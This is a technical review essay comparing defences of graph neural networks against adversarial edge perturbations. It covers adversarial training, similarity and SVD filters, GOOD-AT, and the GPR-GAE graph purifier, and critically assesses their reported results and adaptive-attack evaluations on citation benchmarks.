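The two results are compatible because the attacks work differently. Xu and colleagues' attack uses a larger budget to search for the most damaging combination of edges. The intrusion attacks use random targets, so adding 20 flows mostly repeats the kind of change made by adding one. A detector that has learned to discount unusual benign flows may still work when there are many of them. The training intensities of 1 to 5 also measure something different from the number of flows the attacker adds, so the larger test attacks may not have been stronger than the training changes.

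In the attack tests, Galli and colleagues measured only the share of malicious flows that the detectors found, so the hardened detectors might also have raised more false alarms. They compared the method only with undefended detectors. Comparing it with a version that attaches the fake flows to random endpoints would show whether choosing poorly connected nodes matters. An attacker who selects targets using the hardened detector's gradients would be a much harder test.

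## Cleaning the graph instead of hardening the classifier

Adversarial training leaves false edges in the graph and trains the network to tolerate them. The main alternative is to remove or weaken those edges before an ordinary network classifies the nodes. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that one network can't easily be both accurate and resistant to attack, so separate models should handle classification and defence. On unseen Cora nodes, their purifier kept an ordinary GPRGNN at 71% accuracy under an attack that reduced an adversarially trained one to 61%.

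### Filters with fixed rules

The first methods of this kind used simple rules. Jaccard-GCN deletes an edge if the Jaccard similarity of the two papers it joins is below a threshold. This similarity is the number of words the papers share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Two 20-word papers with four words in common score 4/36, or 0.11. At the threshold of 0.01 that Lee and Park used, these papers would keep their edge even if they shared only one word (1/39, or 0.026). An attacker who knows the rule can easily find new neighbours that pass.

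SVD-GCN instead uses a low-rank approximation of the adjacency matrix. A group of papers that often cite one another forms a strong pattern in the matrix, while a single link between two groups adds little to any pattern, so the approximation mostly removes it. The adaptive attack by Mujkanovic and colleagues brought SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML below 24% by changing only 2% of the edges.

Mujkanovic and colleagues note that designers often chose a filter's rule after studying the edges from a single attack, such as Nettack. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) returns to the similarity filter but uses language-model embeddings, which carry more information about a paper's topic than a word list does. An attacker who can compute the same embeddings could still look for neighbours that pass the filter.

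### GOOD-AT: a detector trained on attacks

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, replaced the fixed rule with one learned from attacks. They point out that an image perturbation blends into the pixels, whereas a false edge is a separate item that a defender can delete once it has been found. Their method, GOOD-AT, works as follows:

1. Train a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and freeze its weights.
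2. Attack the GCN with PGD.
3. Train a small network, the detector, to tell the attack's edges from the original ones. Its input is the GCN's output for the two nodes together with their features.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 20 times. PGD samples its final edges at random, so each detector trains on different examples.
5. When the network is in use, delete every edge that at least one detector flags, then classify the nodes with the frozen GCN.

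GOOD-AT therefore uses attack examples, as adversarial training does, but only to train its detectors. The classifier never has to predict the same label for a node after an attack has replaced the node's neighbours. GOOD-AT needs at most 20 attacks in total, while adversarial training needs a new one for every weight update.

Deleting an edge whenever any detector flags it catches more false edges but also removes more real ones. Suppose each of 20 detectors catches 20% of the false edges and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. If their decisions were independent, together they would delete 99% of the false edges and 18% of the real ones. In practice their mistakes probably overlap, which would reduce both figures.

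With the test nodes hidden during training and a 10% PGD attack, GOOD-AT kept 76.0% accuracy on Cora, compared with 70.3% for Jaccard-GCN and 59.3% for a GCN. On Citeseer, the accuracies were 69.2%, 59.8% and 49.8%. The comparison did not include an adversarially trained network, and the attack targeted the GCN and did not account for the detectors.

Li and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks. One discards any sampled edge that a detector flags and draws another. The other adds a penalty for flagged edges to the attack's loss. On Cora with a 15% budget, GOOD-AT's accuracy was 81.6% under ordinary PGD, and the adaptive attacks lowered it to 76.5% and 78.6%. An undefended GCN fell to 66.4% under ordinary PGD. Li and colleagues hypothesise, without proof, that edges that look normal enough to escape detection also do less damage.

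These results are weaker evidence than they look. The first adaptive attack rejects flagged edges only after its search has finished. If it excluded them from the start, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did for Jaccard-GCN, it would optimise over only the edges that can pass the detector. The adaptive tests were also transductive, so the detectors had already learned to accept the test nodes' real edges.

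### Splitting the loss into two parts

Lee and Park start from the loss that adversarial training minimises. They call a node affected if a changed edge is close enough to alter its prediction, which for a two-layer GCN means within two hops. If λ is the share of unaffected nodes, the loss becomes

λ · (average loss of unaffected nodes on the clean graph) + (1 − λ) · (average loss of affected nodes under the worst attack)

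The first part is the accuracy term and the second the robustness term.

Suppose ten papers are linked in a chain and an attacker adds an edge between papers 1 and 3. Papers 1 to 5 are within two hops of one end of the new edge, so λ is 0.5. If the average loss is 0.2 for the unaffected papers and 1.4 for the affected ones, the total is 0.8. If the attacker instead links papers 3 and 8, all ten papers are affected, so λ is 0 and the accuracy term disappears. If the average loss is then 0.9, the total is also 0.9, and the second edge does more damage than the first.

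The formula rewrites one average as a weighted sum of two, which is correct for any particular attacked graph. But the attack also determines which nodes are affected, so one can't fix λ first and then maximise only the second term, as the formula appears to do. In the example, keeping λ at 0.5 would miss the worse attack.

The split also doesn't prove that accuracy and robustness conflict, since both terms use the nodes' original labels and a single network might do well on both. Lee and Park's case for a conflict depends on a further argument, shared by Li and colleagues, that a large attack can change a node's surroundings so much that its old label no longer fits (the over-robustness problem). Lee and Park conclude that trainers have to keep the budget small to protect clean accuracy, which leaves the network exposed to larger attacks.

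That is plausible for some attacks, but λ poorly predicts how much accuracy a network will lose. If 20% of Cora's edges changed at random, almost every node would have a change within two hops, and the accuracy term would nearly vanish. GPRGNN reaches ten hops, so even fewer nodes would be unaffected. Yet GPRGNN kept its clean accuracy on citation graphs when Gosch and colleagues trained it with a 20% budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues also found no trade-off among the defences they tested. Defences with higher clean accuracy tended to be more robust, although none used adversarial training.

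### A purifier trained on random changes

Lee and Park's purifier, GPR-GAE, is a graph auto-encoder, a network that turns each node into a list of numbers and predicts the edges from these lists. It trains on randomly perturbed copies of the clean graph. For a graph with 1,000 edges, the training procedure adds 1,500 random false ones, then removes 20% of each kind, leaving 800 real and 1,200 false edges. It also gives the remaining edges random weights, with the largest up to three times the smallest.

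The purifier gives each pair of nodes a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the scores of all original edges, including those just removed, towards 1 and the scores of added edges towards 0. A smaller term in the loss penalises differences between the scores for the two directions of an edge.

GPR-GAE encodes the graph with eight GPRGNN-style filters, with reaches from zero to seven hops. Each filter beyond the first learns its own weights, and the purifier keeps the filters' outputs separate. An ordinary GCN would be a poor encoder for this task because it averages over neighbours, which makes two nodes joined by a false edge more alike and the edge look real. When Lee and Park replaced the filters with a two-layer GCN, the purifier did much worse under attack on Citeseer.

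The purifier can train on far more false edges than adversarial training can, because it never has to match a heavily altered neighbourhood to the node's original class. However, it trains on random changes, while an attacker chooses edges deliberately, so the method relies on the attacker's edges looking more like random edges than real citations.

### Cleaning in several steps

When the network is in use, the purifier updates the edge weights repeatedly:

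A ← A + α(f(A) − A)

Here f(A) contains the purifier's scores and α is the step size. With α = 0.5, the weight of an edge with score 0.4 drops from 1 to 0.7. Lee and Park use α = 1, which sets the weight directly to the score. Weakening a false edge makes its two endpoints less similar in the next step, so its score can fall further. The process stops when the weights hardly change, or after five steps. The classifier then uses the fractional weights without rounding them.

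Lee and Park's running-time analysis counts only edges already in the graph. The purifier therefore appears to weaken false edges without restoring edges an attacker has deleted.

They prove that the repeated updates converge if the purifier is a contraction near the clean graph, meaning that for any two nearby graphs A and B,

‖f(A) − f(B)‖ ≤ L‖A − B‖, with L < 1

Each update then multiplies the distance between two graphs by at most 1 − α(1 − L). With L = 0.4 and α = 1, five updates reduce the distance to at most about 1% of its original value.

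To check the assumption, Lee and Park compared 100 pairs of randomly perturbed versions of each test graph. The largest ratios they found on six graphs were between 0.28 and 0.46. This supports the assumption for random changes, but an attacker might find a pair with a larger ratio. Convergence also doesn't mean the result is correct. A purifier that gave every edge a score of 0.5 would satisfy the condition with L = 0 and converge immediately, without separating real edges from false ones.

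### Results on unseen nodes

Lee and Park followed Gosch and colleagues' inductive set-up. Their attacks used full knowledge of each network and followed gradients through both the purifier and the classifier. The table gives accuracy on Cora in per cent. The adversarially trained networks used pseudo-labels and PR-BCD with a 20% budget. The classifiers behind the purifier were trained normally, without pseudo-labels.

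| Network | Clean | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 79.4 | 51.2 | 46.9 | 29.3 |
| GCN, self-trained | 82.5 | 60.7 | 52.7 | 37.2 |
| GCN, adversarially trained | 80.3 | 61.6 | 51.7 | 34.6 |
| GCN with purifier | 79.4 | 74.1 | 69.7 | 61.3 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 81.4 | 55.6 | 49.4 | 33.1 |
| GPRGNN, self-trained | 81.1 | 60.2 | 51.8 | 36.8 |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5 | 68.5 | 61.1 | 48.5 |
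| GPRGNN with purifier | 81.6 | 76.4 | 70.6 | 64.2 |

The purifier beat adversarial training under every attack in the table, and its lead grew as the attack got stronger. Purifying the graph also made the choice of classifier less important. Under a 25% PR-BCD attack, the two adversarially trained networks differed by nine points, while the two purified ones differed by one.

Part of the purifier's lead over GPRGNN may come from a weak rerun of the older method. In Gosch and colleagues' own tests on Cora, GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD kept 72.1% under a 25% LR-BCD attack and 66.3% under PR-BCD. The purifier leads those figures by about four points, instead of eight to ten. The data splits may differ, so neither comparison is exact.

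Lee and Park also plot results for Citeseer, Cora-ML, PubMed and the heterophilic graph Chameleon. In these plots, the purifier did better than adversarial training with all four types of network they tested.

To compare the purifier with older filters, they computed PR-BCD attacks against an ordinary GCN and tested every method on the altered graphs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the attack budget in the column headings.

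| Method | Citeseer, clean | PubMed, clean | Citeseer, 25% | PubMed, 25% | Citeseer, 50% | PubMed, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.5 | 75.1 | 40.0 | 37.1 | 25.3 | 24.1 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 69.8 | 74.3 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 40.6 | 36.0 |
| SVD-GCN | 66.7 | 70.7 | 59.8 | 68.0 | 46.7 | 61.4 |
| GOOD-AT | 68.1 | 73.0 | 60.8 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 68.9 |
| GPR-GAE with GCN | 71.2 | 75.1 | 68.7 | 73.5 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

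GPR-GAE did best under attack and had almost no effect on clean accuracy. The adaptive results on Cora are much better evidence for GPR-GAE than this table, because SVD-GCN also does well here despite being defeated by an adaptive attack on Cora-ML. It reaches 61% on PubMed under the heaviest attack.

### Running time

Lee and Park do not report running times. Jia and colleagues found that GPR-GAE took 24.6 seconds on PubMed, including 200 rounds of classifier training, and used 3.5 GB of memory. A GCN alone took 2.3 seconds and used 1.5 GB. They did not time adversarial training, but it needs at least 21 times as many gradient computations as ordinary training if each attack takes 20 steps, so the purifier is probably no slower to train than an adversarially trained network. But the purifier has to run up to five times whenever the graph changes, while an adversarially trained network takes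 no longer to use than an ordinary one.

### What training without labels changes

The purifier learns from edges, which are plentiful even when labels are scarce. PubMed has about 44,000 edges but only 60 labelled nodes in its usual split. False edges can appear anywhere in the training graph, so the purifier also learns from regions far from any label. It needs no pseudo-labels, so errors in them can't affect its training.

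The classifier still needs labels, though. If it misclassifies half the nodes on the clean graph, restoring that graph perfectly would still leave half the nodes misclassified. Lee and Park found that accuracy under attack tended to follow the classifier's clean accuracy. Pseudo-labels can therefore still help train the classifier. On Cora, self-training with them raised the GCN's clean accuracy by three points.

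All their tests on the small citation graphs used 20 labels per class. With fewer labels, the purifier should have a larger advantage over adversarial training, but they did not test this.

### The case for adversarial training

A purifier is another model that an attacker can try to fool. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) considers an attacker who knows every detail of the defence and looks for edges that get past the purifier. Lee and Park used adaptive attacks on Cora and tried eight loss functions and three block sizes to strengthen them. But these attacks all followed gradients, which can become small or unreliable over five passes through a purifier. A gradient-free search such as EvA, which needs only the final predictions, would be a valuable additional test.

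On ogbn-arxiv, Lee and Park could not run an adaptive attack because it needed too much memory. The main consequence is that nobody knows how well the purifier works there against a determined attacker, although Lee and Park suggest that the memory requirement could count as an advantage of the defence. Under a 25% attack computed against an ordinary GCN, the purifier raised accuracy only from 43.1% to 49.2%. Gosch and colleagues did test adversarial training on this graph with adaptive attacks.

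Cleaning can also remove useful edges. A real citation between distant topics may look much like a false one. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, deleted the 20% of Citeseer's edges that a robustness score marked as least stable. Accuracy on the clean graph fell from 68.4% to 66.2%. A rather weak attack that added 678 false edges lowered the unpruned network's accuracy by the same amount. GPR-GAE has much less of this problem, but it still lowered a GCN's clean accuracy on ogbn-arxiv from 70.8% to 69.1%.

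Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. In Lee and Park's tests on Cora, adversarially trained GPRGNN was 1.6 points less accurate than self-trained GPRGNN, which is within the variation between runs. APPNP trained with LR-BCD scored 82.4%, compared with 82.3% with self-training alone. Gosch and colleagues found small gains for GPRGNN on Citeseer and PubMed. The purifier's main advantage on these graphs is higher accuracy under attack, which the supposed conflict between accuracy and robustness does little to explain.

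Both approaches need a clean graph for training. Jia and colleagues tested GPR-GAE on graphs that Metattack had already poisoned. On Cora, with a 25% budget, GPR-GAE reached only 56.2% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for an undefended GCN, probably because the purifier had learned to treat the false edges as real.

GPR-GAE and GOOD-AT also correct only edges, whereas adversarial training can include changes to node features. A defender could clean the edges and then use an adversarially trained classifier, but Lee and Park paired their purifier only with ordinary and self-trained classifiers.
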